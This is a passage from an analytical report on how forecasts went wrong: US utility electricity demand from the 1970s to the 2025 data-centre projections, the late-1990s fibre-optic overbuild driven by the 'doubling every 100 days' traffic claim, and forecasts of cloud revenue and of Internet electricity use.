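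Nuclear power accounted for most of the cancellations. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities announced in the second half of 1974 that they would defer about half of all nuclear projects, and they cancelled nine units. Between 1972 and 1983 they cancelled more than 100 nuclear units, over twice as many as coal units. By 1984 US utilities had ordered a total of 246 GW of nuclear capacity and cancelled about 110 GW of it, so at most 55% could be completed. That is almost the same as the share of authorised railway mileage that British companies had built by 1852. Utilities had invested almost $10 billion in 26 of the abandoned sites.

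Slower demand growth was only one reason for the cancellations. In constant dollars, a nuclear plant due for completion in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as one completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants had roughly tripled. Utilities also had trouble raising money. By 1981 their shares sold for an average of 70% of book value (the accounting value of their assets less their debts), so issuing new shares to pay for a plant diluted the existing ones. A forecast that underestimates the cost per unit can therefore also overestimate how much gets built, because the owner may no longer be able to afford the plan.

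Even with these cancellations, generating capacity rose by almost 50% from 1973 to 1982. The average reserve margin rose from about 21% to about 33%, after peaking at 37%, because utilities kept finishing plants they had started before they accepted that growth had slowed. Customers paid for much of the surplus. The Washington Public Power Supply System, which had borrowed to build new plants, defaulted on its bonds in one of the largest municipal failures in US history (Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers*).

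In 1977, the same year as the forecast of 5.7% growth, the Federal Power Commission warned of a "distinct possibility" of electricity shortages as early as 1979. It said they would "almost certainly" come by the mid-1980s, according to EPRI Journal (1978), the magazine of the utilities' research institute.

### The forecasts become too low

The utilities kept cutting their forecasts until the forecasts were too low. *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2004) compared NERC's forecasts of US summer peak demand since 1983 with actual demand. It found that every ten-year forecast old enough to check had been too low, and that the five-year forecasts were too low as well. This does not contradict Nelson and colleagues, because when they wrote in 1989, ten-year results existed only for forecasts from the 1970s.

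Weather can cause errors in a single year's forecast of peak demand, because the forecasts assume average temperatures, as a letter in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Letters to the Editor* objected. In 1988 peak demand was 5.8% higher than utilities had forecast a year earlier, but the error in total electricity was 3.0%, according to Hudson. Ordinary variation in the weather should produce errors in both directions, so it can't easily explain twenty years of errors in one, although the ten-year periods overlap so heavily that they amount to perhaps two independent tests.

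In 2000 NERC conceded that it had substantially underestimated demand, which it blamed on extreme weather and a strong economy (*Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand*, Oil & Gas Journal, 2000). In 1990 utilities had forecast growth of 2.0% a year. Over the next ten years demand grew by about 3% a year in the eastern grid, 2.4% in the western grid and 3.2% in Texas. Underestimating growth by one percentage point a year makes a ten-year forecast about 10% too low.

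The utilities now had reasons to prefer low forecasts. Regulators had refused to let some of them charge customers for plants that turned out to be unnecessary, and a low forecast reduced the pressure to commit to another plant. A utility could also get higher rates by forecasting low sales. But Hudson notes that organisations without those motives were forecasting similar growth. For 1990 to 2000, the federal Energy Information Administration expected 1.8% a year and the Gas Research Institute 1.5%. The two scenarios in the federal government's National Energy Strategy, at 2.6% and 2.9%, assumed faster economic growth. They looked too high compared with the others but were probably the closest to actual growth.

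NERC's uncertainty range was also too narrow. In 1992 it gave an 80% probability that peak demand would grow by between 0.7% and 2.9% a year from 1991 to 2001. Hudson pointed out that NERC's forecast from ten years earlier was outside the equivalent range for total electricity. Growth in the eastern grid and in Texas exceeded the top of the range over nearly the same decade.

### Twelve western utilities and one recession

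In *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (2016), Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared forecasts from the long-term plans that twelve utilities in the western United States filed between 2003 and 2007 with actual load up to 2014. Where a utility had reported expected savings from energy efficiency separately, they subtracted these from its forecast to make the comparison fair.

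Eleven of the twelve utilities overestimated the growth of electricity consumption. The average forecast was 1.6% a year, while actual growth averaged about zero. Summed over all years and utilities, the forecasts exceeded actual consumption by 7.5%, but accuracy varied widely between companies. Portland General Electric's forecasts were 19% too high over the period, Puget Sound Energy's were 1% too high, and NorthWestern Energy's were 2% too low. Forecasts of peak demand were more scattered. Of the eleven utilities that reported them, eight overestimated growth, one was right, and two underestimated it by at least 1.5 percentage points a year.

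The recession that began in 2008 explains much of the error. It hit all twelve utilities at once, so their forecasts are closer to one test of a forecasting method than to twelve. But the utilities kept overestimating demand after the recession began. Avista, in the Pacific Northwest, wrote in 2009 that the recession would end by 2011, and still assumed so in 2011. It first reported that jobs and population in its area had begun to recover in its 2015 plan. Most of the utilities expected a quick recovery like those that followed earlier recessions. About three quarters of them used outside economic forecasts, so a mistake in one forecast could affect several utilities. A journal version of the study, *Long term load forecasting accuracy in electric utility integrated resource planning*, names overestimated economic growth as a key reason for the errors.

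Better models would have helped only a little, since utilities with more complex models had only somewhat smaller errors. Errors were larger at utilities with a large share of industrial customers. These customers often tell a utility when they plan to move in or expand, but rarely when they are about to close, so a forecast based on their reports will include most openings and expansions but few closures.

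The utilities in the sample added roughly as much generating capacity as they had planned, even though demand had not grown as they expected. Some of the new capacity replaced about 2.5 GW of old plants, but Carvallo and colleagues found no direct relationship between changes in load and what utilities bought. The size of a demand error is a poor guide to how much of their plans companies will build. An error of a few percentage points a year contributed to mass cancellations in the 1970s, while a smaller one in the 2000s had little visible effect on capacity.

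Demand across the country had also become harder to model. A planner at PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, told the trade publication Utility Dive that consumption had become much less closely tied to economic growth. RMI calculates that, for at least a decade, planners overestimated demand by about one percentage point for each year of the forecast. While demand was growing, an overestimate meant that plants opened a few years early, but once growth stopped, some of them might never be needed.

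### The fan opens upward

Since 2022 utilities have raised their demand forecasts every year, mainly because of data centres. The *National Load Growth Report 2025*, by the power-sector consulting firm Grid Strategies, adds up the five-year forecasts that US utilities and grid operators filed with federal regulators. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* projects ten-year growth in electricity demand for North America.

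| Forecast year | Five-year growth in US summer peak, GW | Ten-year growth in North American summer peak, GW |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 55 |
| 2023 | 38 | 80 |
| 2024 | 64 | 132 |
| 2025 | 166 | 224 |

The increase of 224 GW is 24% of peak demand in 2025, Utility Dive reports. That is about 2.2% a year, less than half the growth rate that utilities forecast in 1977. The forecast has changed unusually quickly, and an unusually large share of it depends on one kind of customer, data centres, which account for about 90 GW, or 55%, of the growth expected by 2030.

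Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026), in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, a Grid Strategies study, argue that NERC's demand forecast is too high. NERC adds up what utilities report, and each utility relies on what its customers say. A developer may prepare several sites but intend to build on only one, and no utility can see the developer's plans elsewhere, so the same project can be counted more than once. The railway traffic takers of the 1840s double-counted coach passengers in a similar way. Brooks and colleagues also say NERC's method is inconsistent, because it counts a new power plant only after the plant has signed a connection agreement but counts a data centre at an earlier stage.

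As an alternative, the review cites the investment bank TD Cowen, which estimated that the supply of chips would limit US data-centre growth to 65 GW. If that is right, growth will be 0.72 times the 90 GW forecast. But the TD Cowen report dates from May 2024, and chip production has grown very fast since then. Four environmental groups commissioned the review, and its conclusion that the grid is at less risk than NERC believes suits their case against keeping old plants open.

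A rough check on spending gives the 90 GW more support. At Epoch AI's estimate of $29 billion a gigawatt, it would cost about $2.6 trillion over five years, or a little over $500 billion a year. Five hyperscalers alone spent nearly that much on capex in 2025. Some of that money went to other countries or to things other than data centres, and not every data centre is for AI, so the check shows only that the total is affordable at roughly the current rate of spending, not that developers will find the sites, power and equipment in time.

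### Counting the same data centre twice

Some developers file several connection requests for one project and go ahead wherever they can connect soonest. Bessasparis and colleagues, at the consulting firm E3, call this "queue shopping". It is hard to say how many requests are duplicates because nobody has a complete national list of data centres.

The best evidence comes from Ohio, where regulators approved a tariff that makes new data centres pay for twelve years for 85% of the electricity they request, whether they use it or not. Requests to the utility AEP Ohio then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. At least some of the 17 GW drop probably came from developers who had never been sure of building there, but others may have moved real projects to states with easier terms, which would leave national capacity unchanged. Georgia Power's list of expected large customers shrank by 6 GW in one quarter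 of 2025. Staff in Georgia said that data centres were mostly falling short of expectations because of cancellations, delays and a low rate of completion.

*Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that similar measures against speculative projects were taking shape across the country by September 2026. These measures should make later forecasts more reliable, but they will also make them harder to compare with earlier ones, since 10 GW of requests backed by a twelve-year payment is much stronger evidence of future demand than 10 GW of requests that were free to make.

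Data centres that do open often draw less power than their owners requested. The Californian utility PG&E found that the data centres' peak load averaged about 67% of the nameplate figure. In another utility's area, E3 found that fewer than half had a load factor above 80% of their reported peak. No compute is missing if owners requested more power than their equipment can draw, but some is missing if the halls are still half empty, as they often are in the first few years.

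Peak load can also fall short of the forecast for reasons that reduce compute only slightly. A data centre may run on its own generators, or cut its demand for a few hours when the grid is under strain. The Texas grid operator assumes that emergency rules of this kind will reduce the growth in its peak demand by 84%. Inferring the number of chips in Texas from peak load would therefore give far too low a figure.

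### The incentive to forecast high

Utilities can earn a regulated return on new plants even if the plants are seldom used, which gives them a motive to forecast high demand. Customers bear much of the risk that the demand won't appear. In Ohio, critics blame ambitious data-centre forecasts for higher bills, according to Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills*.

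This incentive does not explain the whole record. *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast* (Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues) compared Georgia Power's forecasts with its actual peaks. The forecasts from 2007 to 2016 were consistently too high, but those from 2017 until the steep increase of 2023 were fairly close, even though the company earned its profits the same way throughout. The paper also simulated data-centre growth in four southeastern states 100,000 times and found that the utilities' forecasts were higher than the vast majority of the results. But it took its growth rates from forecasts by banks, consultants and research bodies, and assumed that the Southeast would grow at the same rate as the country. The simulation therefore shows that the utilities expect more growth than other forecasters do, but not whether the utilities' forecasts are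 too high.

Utilities can reply that a shortage costs more than a surplus. RMI criticizes overbuilding but accepts that planners have good reason to err on the high side, because a shortage can cause blackouts, while they can spread the cost of an unneeded plant over many customers. If each gigawatt of shortage costs S and each gigawatt of surplus costs E, the plan with the lowest average cost is to build enough capacity to meet demand with probability S/(S + E). If a shortage costs three times as much as a surplus, that probability is 75%, so a sensible utility will build too much three times out of four.

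That is a good argument for building more capacity than expected demand requires, but not for raising the demand forecast itself. A utility that does both adds the same safety margin twice. Forecasters seldom make clear whether a published figure is a best guess or a cautious planning figure, and anyone who treats a planning figure as a best guess will overestimate how many data centres will be built.

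Actual growth has been much slower so far than the new forecasts imply. NERC's *Record Load Growth, High Temperatures Expected to Strain Grid This Summer* (2025) projected that peak demand across North America would rise by 10 GW in 2025, more than double the previous year's rise. To add 166 GW in five years, the United States alone would need to average 33 GW a year. Growth would be slow at first if most of the data centres are still under construction, so the slow start is weak evidence against the forecast for 2030. But if peak demand rose by 10 GW in each of the first two years, it would have to rise by almost 49 GW in each of the other three to reach the forecast.

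## Why did fibre-optic builders end up with far more capacity than traffic?

Electricity forecasters usually misjudged growth by a few percentage points a year. American telecoms companies made a much larger mistake in the late 1990s. Many planned long-distance networks believing that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which is about 12.5-fold growth a year, when it was doubling about once a year. They laid huge amounts of optical fibre, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. In the same years, engineers found ways to send about a hundred times as much data down each strand.

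### Where the 100 days came from

The claim was close to the truth in 1995 and 1996. Until the end of 1994, most long-distance Internet traffic in the United States ran over NSFNET, a government-funded backbone (the main lines that link local networks) whose managers kept precise records. It carried about 16 terabytes (16 trillion bytes) in December 1994. Two years later, American backbones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month, according to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001), so traffic had doubled about every 110 days. They attribute the spurt mainly to web browsers, which made the Internet usable for the general public, and to subscribers of online services such as AOL, who began using it at about the same time. In 1997 growth fell back to about 100% a year, its rate in the early 1990s.

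A shortage of capacity caused part of that slowdown. In 2010 Odlyzko asked network operators on a mailing list what they remembered. Several said that in 1997 equipment makers did not have the technology to handle the traffic, and that local telephone companies were slow to supply lines. Network companies then expanded very quickly in 1997 and 1998, so anyone who judged demand by the pace of construction would have thought the explosion was continuing.

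The telecoms company WorldCom owned UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet backbones. An industry association later traced the claim to a WorldCom press release of February 1997, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*. Also in 1997, the software company Inktomi published a white paper that credited the figure to Mike O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. In April 1998 the claim appeared twice in the US Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy*. One passage calls it UUNET's estimate and the introduction states it as fact, but both cite the Inktomi paper. The Associated Press then attributed the claim to the government. By then it was more than a year out of date, because Inktomi's data ended in 1996.

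The growth figure may have described capacity rather than traffic. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a 2002 Wall Street Journal article by Dreazen, cited people familiar with UUNET who said that it routinely counted the capacity of its lines as traffic. WorldCom officials told the newspaper that the figure had referred to the capacity of their own network. Odlyzko found an email from the end of 2000 in which O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. Yet in September 2000, UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, said that Internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years.

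Counting capacity as traffic makes a demand forecast circular, because every new line a company builds becomes evidence that it needs more. There were public signs of a problem. In early 1998 John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's Internet business, said in an interview that its Internet revenue was doubling each year and that the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. Both could be true if UUNET had cut its prices by about 80%, but it had not.

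Some engineers thought that critics of the claim were confusing UUNET with the Internet. Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNET, objected in a message that Min (2010) quotes that each provider could measure only its own backbone, so O'Dell must have been describing UUNET's traffic. Odlyzko replied that his paper had made this clear, and that O'Dell and Sidgmore were mostly talking about capacity. On Yu's reading, O'Dell may have been right, but the Commerce Department was wrong to apply one company's growth to the whole Internet, because a provider can grow much faster than the industry by winning customers from its rivals. An engineer who signs as jy (2010) recalled that doubling every 9 to 12 months was a reasonable figure at the time, and suggested that doubling every 100 days might have been a brief spike when a provider connected a backlog of customers.

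### Measuring traffic without the companies' data

In *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T used several independent methods to estimate US backbone traffic at the end of 1997, and checked whether the results agreed. They had to estimate it because the providers did not publish detailed figures.

The traffic estimate began with home users. About 20 million accounts were each online for about 25 hours a month and received about 5,000 bits a second while connected, which comes to roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so the total had to be at least 2,000 terabytes a month.

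The five largest public exchange points, where providers hand traffic to one another, carried about 1,200 terabytes a month. Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that half of all traffic never left its provider and that 40% of the rest went through private connections. That left 30% for the public exchanges, which implied total traffic of 4,000 terabytes a month. The provider MCI reported carrying about 740 terabytes a month. Observers believed that MCI had 20% to 30% of the market, which implied a total of 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes.

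These estimates depend on guesses about market shares, so the true total could be well outside the range. But a constant error in the shares would not affect the growth rate, and traffic through the exchange points had also been growing by about 100% a year. The table gives their later estimates, which Odlyzko extended to 2002 in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. The last column shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

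| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | With doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 236,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

A forecaster who applied the 100-day claim at the end of 1997 would have expected Internet traffic to grow about 25,000-fold in four years. Traffic grew about 16-fold, which gives an actual-to-forecast ratio of about 0.0006 and an annual growth error of −84%.

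Simple arithmetic would have exposed the mistake, as with the railway forecasts of the 1840s. The traffic in the table's last column for the end of 2000 equals about 750,000 bits a second, around the clock, for each of 150 million American Internet users. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, which includes a similar calculation, most users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

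Other experts disagreed about how fast traffic was growing, but their estimates were all far below the claim that it doubled every 100 days. Larry Roberts, one of the Internet's early designers, thought traffic was growing fourfold a year by 2001, while Vint Cerf, another early designer, put past growth at 80% to 100% a year, according to Caslon, a consultancy. CAIDA's *what happened instead of measurement*, from a group that studies Internet data, suggests that traffic doubled every 12 to 18 months for the rest of the 1990s. Even Roberts's figure was less than a third of the growth that the 100-day claim implied.

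Many people in the industry also believed that new capacity would create its own traffic. The investment analyst Jack Grubman wrote in April 1998 that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". A month later the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to the United States and announced that use of the new line had been "brisk". But by its own statistics, traffic rose by less than a third, and use of the link fell from nearly 60% of capacity to about 35%. On the transatlantic link of the Swiss academic network SWITCH, traffic grew by a steady 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001, while capacity grew by 165% a year. When the link's capacity suddenly tripled in December 1998, at a time of heavy congestion, traffic growth sped up only briefly.

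### Most of the network was not the Internet

Builders also applied the Internet's supposed growth rate to long-distance networks as a whole, although the Internet used only about 10% of those networks' bandwidth at the end of 1997. Telephone calls used 45% and grew by about 10% a year. Companies' private data networks used the other 45% and grew by about 40% a year.

If each part had kept growing at its own rate for four years, total demand would have been

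0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ ≈ 0.66 + 1.73 + 1.60 ≈ 4.0

times its starting level, which matches Odlyzko's estimate that demand grew about fourfold. The private networks are the least certain part. Coffman and Odlyzko's first paper put the growth of private lines at 15% to 20% a year, though it counted some faster-growing corporate services separately. At that rate total demand would have grown about threefold.

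The same calculation shows how much each mistake contributed:

| Assumption about the four years after 1997 | Growth in total demand |
|---|---|
| Each part grows at its measured rate | 4-fold |
| All traffic doubles every year, like the Internet | 16-fold |
| Only Internet traffic doubles every 100 days | about 2,500-fold |
| All traffic doubles every 100 days | about 25,000-fold |

The overestimate of demand came mostly from the false belief that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. A forecaster who applied that rate only to Internet traffic would have overestimated demand about 600-fold, whereas one who applied the Internet's true growth rate to all traffic would have overestimated it fourfold.

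The Internet's small share of traffic also explains why the industry had earlier underestimated demand. While voice dominated, total demand grew slowly. Internet traffic was doubling every year, but planners hardly noticed because it was still too small to add much to the total.

### A hundred times more data in each fibre

A fibre can carry several colours of light at once. In wavelength multiplexing, a separate laser sends each data stream in its own colour, and equipment at the far end separates the colours. Adding a colour to an existing fibre adds capacity, as laying another fibre would, but without any digging.

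Telecoms companies and their suppliers badly underestimated how far this technology would go. Around 1990 they argued that nobody would need it, and around 1995 most of them thought eight colours would be enough for the foreseeable future. By 2002 a carrier could buy a system that sent 80 colours down one fibre, each carrying 10 billion bits a second. The total, 800 billion bits a second, was more than twice the average traffic on all US Internet backbones combined.

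Odlyzko estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the mileage of long-distance fibre in the United States grew about fivefold and the capacity of each fibre about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew fourfold. Without better equipment, the new fibre would have raised the ratio of capacity to demand by only 25%, rather than 125-fold. If the new equipment worked on older fibre, the fibre already in the ground in 1997 could have carried a hundred times as much traffic as before, enough to meet the fourfold growth in demand 25 times over.

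The false growth rate hid the fact that equipment was improving much faster than demand was growing. A hundredfold improvement in four years is about 3.2-fold a year, while demand grew about 1.4-fold. But a company that believed demand was growing 12.5-fold a year would conclude that it needed much more fibre as well as better equipment. James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts in late 2000 that supply could not possibly meet demand within the next few years, because traffic was doubling every three or four months.

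Potential capacity is what a network could carry if its owner installed the latest equipment on every strand. Most owners did not intend to do that soon. Strands of glass are cheap compared with digging a trench and acquiring the right to cross land, so a sensible builder lays many more than it needs, up to 432 in one cable, and leaves empty ducts beside them. It can wait to buy the expensive lasers and receivers until it has customers. Much of the 500-fold growth therefore cost very little, so the figure greatly overstates how much money the builders wasted.

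### What engineers knew

Odlyzko's mailing-list discussion also shows why the claim survived so long. By the late 1990s, engineers at large, established networks were sure it was false, because they could see how much traffic other companies exchanged with them and suppliers told them who was buying equipment. Newcomers at small providers were more inclined to believe it, because their own traffic sometimes grew even faster.

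Most engineers who knew the claim was wrong kept quiet. Some did not want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at Genuity, another large provider, worried that if they reported slower growth, people would think the company was losing market share. The claim was also useful in arguments over budgets, because people rarely examine an expansion plan closely when they believe traffic is growing very fast.

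At the end of 2000, AT&T's Internet division was telling customers that Internet traffic grew tenfold a year. Odlyzko met its managers and persuaded them that it was really growing about twofold. AT&T's Internet traffic was growing about fourfold, so its market share was doubling, yet many at the meeting seemed disappointed because they had been using the supposed loss of market share to win more money from the company. One engineer remembered that before 1995 his colleagues had doubled the marketing department's forecasts. At the height of the boom, the marketers told the engineers to plan for twice the capacity that the engineers thought necessary.

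### The networks got built, and the money was lost

Forecasts of construction were much more accurate than forecasts of demand. More than a dozen companies built expensive networks, and by the end of 2001 the United States had about 170 million kilometres of fibre, 23% of it in long-distance systems. The fivefold rise in mileage can't be used to measure forecast accuracy without knowing how many miles the companies had planned. But nothing suggests that they left as much unbuilt as the British railway companies did. The fibre companies that failed had generally built their networks but could not find enough paying traffic.

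Bandwidth prices fell first, by an average of 65% in each of two years, Dreazen reports, which left them at about an eighth of their starting level. If traffic doubles while the price falls by 65%, revenue falls by 30%. The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 telephone conversations fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million by mid-2001, according to Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*.

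Most of the long-distance data carriers then filed for bankruptcy, among them Global Crossing, 360networks and XO Communications. WorldCom failed too, amid more than $7.4 billion of accounting irregularities, so its collapse was not purely a result of the glut. Level 3 survived, although its shares lost more than 95% of their value. It began buying weaker rivals with money from a group led by Warren Buffett. Bankruptcy did not remove the surplus fibre, and companies that emerged without debts could charge even less for using it.

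In a statement to The Economist, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), Odlyzko put the cost of unnecessary networks at $150 billion in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. In *What caused the telecom crash*, he points out that total revenue from telecoms services was still rising, but that the real crash was among equipment suppliers. The world market for optical fibre halved in 2002, according to Graydon's *Optical fiber market waits to rebound* (2003).

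### How much fibre was in use, and for how long?

Journalists often reported that only 3% or 5% of the fibre was in use, but the published figures measure different things:

| What the figure measures | Share in use |
|---|---|
| US capacity carrying traffic, on average (Merrill Lynch, March 2001) | 3% |
| Installed US fibre in use (TeleGeography, 2002) | 2.7% |
| Fibres carrying any traffic (TeleGeography, about 2003) | 10% |
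| Colours in use on those fibres (TeleGeography, about 2003) | 10% |
| Equipped Internet backbone capacity carrying traffic (RHK, about 2003) | 5–15% |

Press reports give two figures from the research firm TeleGeography for the share of fibre in use, 2.7% and 10%. These can't both describe the same thing, and the reports don't explain the difference. TeleGeography's figures for about 2003 imply that carriers were using around 1% of the potential capacity, because they used 10% of the fibres and, on those fibres, 10% of the possible colours of light.

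Low use is normal on data networks, because customers pay for speed at busy moments and owners keep spare lines in case of a break. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) explains that Merrill Lynch's 3% was an average over busy and quiet periods and excluded backup capacity, about 40% of a typical network. Average use was about 15% in the late 1980s, when nobody complained of a glut. By that standard, capacity was about five times what was needed, rather than the thirty times or so that "3% in use" suggests.

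Merrill Lynch expected use to return to 15% in about two years, after which carriers would start buying again. The arithmetic was reasonable, since traffic that doubles every year grows fivefold in 2.3 years. In May 2002, some manufacturers and their trade association were even predicting a shortage, according to *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002). But a year later fibre makers were still waiting for sales to recover. Growth in US Internet traffic had slowed to 85% in 2002, and Cerf expected as little as 40% in 2003.

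The potential capacity would take much longer to fill. Demand had to grow 125-fold to restore the 1997 ratio. If all traffic doubled every year, that would take seven years and end the surplus around 2008. At 40% annual growth, it would take more than fourteen years and end the surplus around 2016. These calculated dates assume that carriers laid no more fibre and that equipment stopped improving. The actual end of the glut is hard to date because each improvement in the equipment added capacity to every strand already in the ground.

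## Did forecasters expect too much or too little of cloud computing?

Cloud computing is the rental of computers and software over the Internet from companies that run them in large data centres. Most forecasts of its revenue were too low. Forecasts of data centres' electricity use made in the 2000s were much too high, and a careful one from 2016 was too low. The amount of computing done in data centres did not closely track either revenue or electricity use.

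### Revenue outran the forecasts

In 2011 the research firm Forrester forecast that sales of public cloud services, which providers offer to any paying customer, would reach about $160 billion in 2020. It raised this forecast to $191 billion in 2014 (Firstpost, *Public cloud market set for 'hypergrowth'*, 2014) and to $236 billion in 2016 (Forrester, *Public Cloud Market Will Grow To $236 Billion In 2020*). A rival firm, Gartner (2018), forecast $260 billion.

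The actual amount spent on cloud computing in 2020 is also uncertain. Gartner estimated it at $270 billion in April 2021, then raised its estimate by 16% to $314 billion in August. Another firm, IDC, estimated $312 billion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Microsoft Azure now tied with AWS as top global cloud services provider* (2021). The table compares the forecasts with both of Gartner's estimates.

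| Forecast for 2020 | $ billion | r if the outcome was $313 billion | r if it was $270 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester, 2011 | 160 | 1.96 | 1.69 |
| Forrester, 2014 | 191 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| Forrester, 2016 | 236 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Gartner, 2018 | 260 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

All four forecasts were too low on either measure. Measured against the higher outcome, Forrester's annual growth error was between 7% and 9% each time. Its analysts kept raising the forecast to account for past growth but still underestimated future growth.

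Gartner and IDC agree on the total partly by coincidence, because they count different things. Gartner includes $46 billion for business processes that companies outsource through the cloud, which IDC leaves out. Without that $46 billion, Gartner's total would be $268 billion. IDC has a separate $49 billion category for system software, which Gartner divides up differently. Forrester used its own definitions, so some of its error may come from comparing its forecasts with other firms' totals.

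A change of definition can make a forecast that was too low look too high. Gartner (2017) forecast a cloud market of $411 billion in 2020, including $151 billion of cloud advertising. Gartner then dropped advertising from its definition, and the 2020 total under the new definition was $314 billion. That is far below the original forecast, but above the $260 billion that Gartner had forecast without advertising.

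In August 2016, IDC's *Worldwide Public Cloud Services Spending Forecast to Reach $195 Billion by 2020* projected that revenue would double from $96.5 billion that year. IDC later put 2020 revenue at $312 billion, so r was 1.6. But IDC also said that growth in 2020, at 24.1%, was in line with the previous four years. At that rate, revenue in 2016 would have been about $132 billion, over a third more than IDC estimated at the time. Revenue therefore grew about 2.4-fold in four years instead of doubling, and r for growth alone was only about 1.17. The rest of the error, roughly two thirds of the total in log terms, came from the 2016 starting figure, because IDC had either missed revenue that year or later counted more services as cloud.

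The same revision changes how accurate an older forecast looks. In 2012 IDC expected revenue to approach $100 billion in 2016, according to APMdigest's *Public IT Cloud Services Spending Will Approach $100 Billion in 2016* (2012). That forecast was almost exactly right by the figure IDC gave in 2016, but about a quarter too low by the figure IDC's later data imply.

### Software was easier to forecast than rented computers

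Forrester forecast revenue from cloud applications, such as email that runs in a browser, much more accurately than revenue from cloud platforms, which include rented machines and the tools for building software on them. In 2014 it expected applications to bring in $131 billion in 2020. IDC put the actual figure at $148 billion and Gartner put it at $121 billion. Forrester expected platforms to bring in $44 billion, but IDC's figures for those services add up to $115 billion and Gartner's to $123 billion, which is 2.6 to 2.8 times the forecast.

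In 2011 Forrester expected the market for public infrastructure services, the rental of basic computing and storage, to shrink as computing became cheaper. It thought customers would move to "virtual private clouds". Other firms may since have counted these as public, so the prediction is hard to score exactly. But falling prices reduce revenue only if use grows more slowly than prices fall, as happened with long-distance bandwidth after 2000. In cloud infrastructure, use grew faster.

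Forecasts did not always improve as the date approached. Gartner forecast 2020 cloud infrastructure revenue of $72 billion in October 2017 and $67 billion in April 2018. Gartner (2019) cut the forecast to $50 billion seven weeks before the year began. Actual revenue was $64.3 billion, up 40.7% from 2019, according to Gartner (2021). The October 2017 forecast was 13% too high, while the last one was 22% too low. About half of the last error arose because Gartner had estimated 2019 revenue at about $40 billion, which it later revised to $45.7 billion. The pandemic probably caused much of the rest, because employers moved to the cloud when their office workers began working from home.

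### "Half of the electric grid"

The best-known forecast of the Internet's electricity use is "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming", which Peter Huber and Mark Mills published in Forbes in May 1999. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins about the electricity used* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the dispute that followed. Huber and Mills estimated that the Internet used 290 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, about 8% of US electricity. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and a constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.8 TWh a year. They thought it "reasonable to project" that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. They also repeated the false claim that traffic was doubling every three months, which had misled the fibre builders.

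They assumed there were at least 100 million devices, so each would have had to use about 2,900 kilowatt-hours a year, or 330 watts day and night. They also assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. In a letter to Forbes, researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and two other organizations replied that a PC and monitor used about 150 watts. Because people switch machines off or let them sleep, an office PC with its monitor and printer averaged about 60 watts over the year. The article's count of business PCs was also twice the actual number.

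Mills answered that his model was consistent with official data. The model put computers at about 6% of US electricity in 1995, and a federal survey had found 4% in commercial buildings alone. But in *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), researchers at the Berkeley laboratory replaced his assumptions with measurements, and his estimate fell by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1% of US electricity. Their fuller assessment, described in *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, put all American office equipment, including network equipment, at about 2%.

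Amory Lovins, of the energy group now called RMI, pointed out that Mills was science adviser to a group funded by the coal industry. Lovins also had a position to defend, having argued for years that efficiency would hold down demand, but national statistics supported him. Koomey notes in *Debunking the myth of the Internet as energy hog, again* that US electricity use grew more slowly from 1996 to 2000 than in the four years before, although the economy grew faster. The 8% figure spread anyway, and Bryce, a journalist, found it in reports by investment banks and gas companies and in a campaign speech by George W. Bush.

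Critics often compare Huber and Mills's forecast that computing would use half the grid's electricity with data centres' share of US electricity in 2010, which was about 2%. A NASEO presentation for state energy officials does this. The comparison is unfair because Huber and Mills also counted PCs and the factories that make chips, but their forecast was still much too high by a broader measure. Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, estimates that all computing used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, fifteen years after their deadline.

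### The doubling that did not happen

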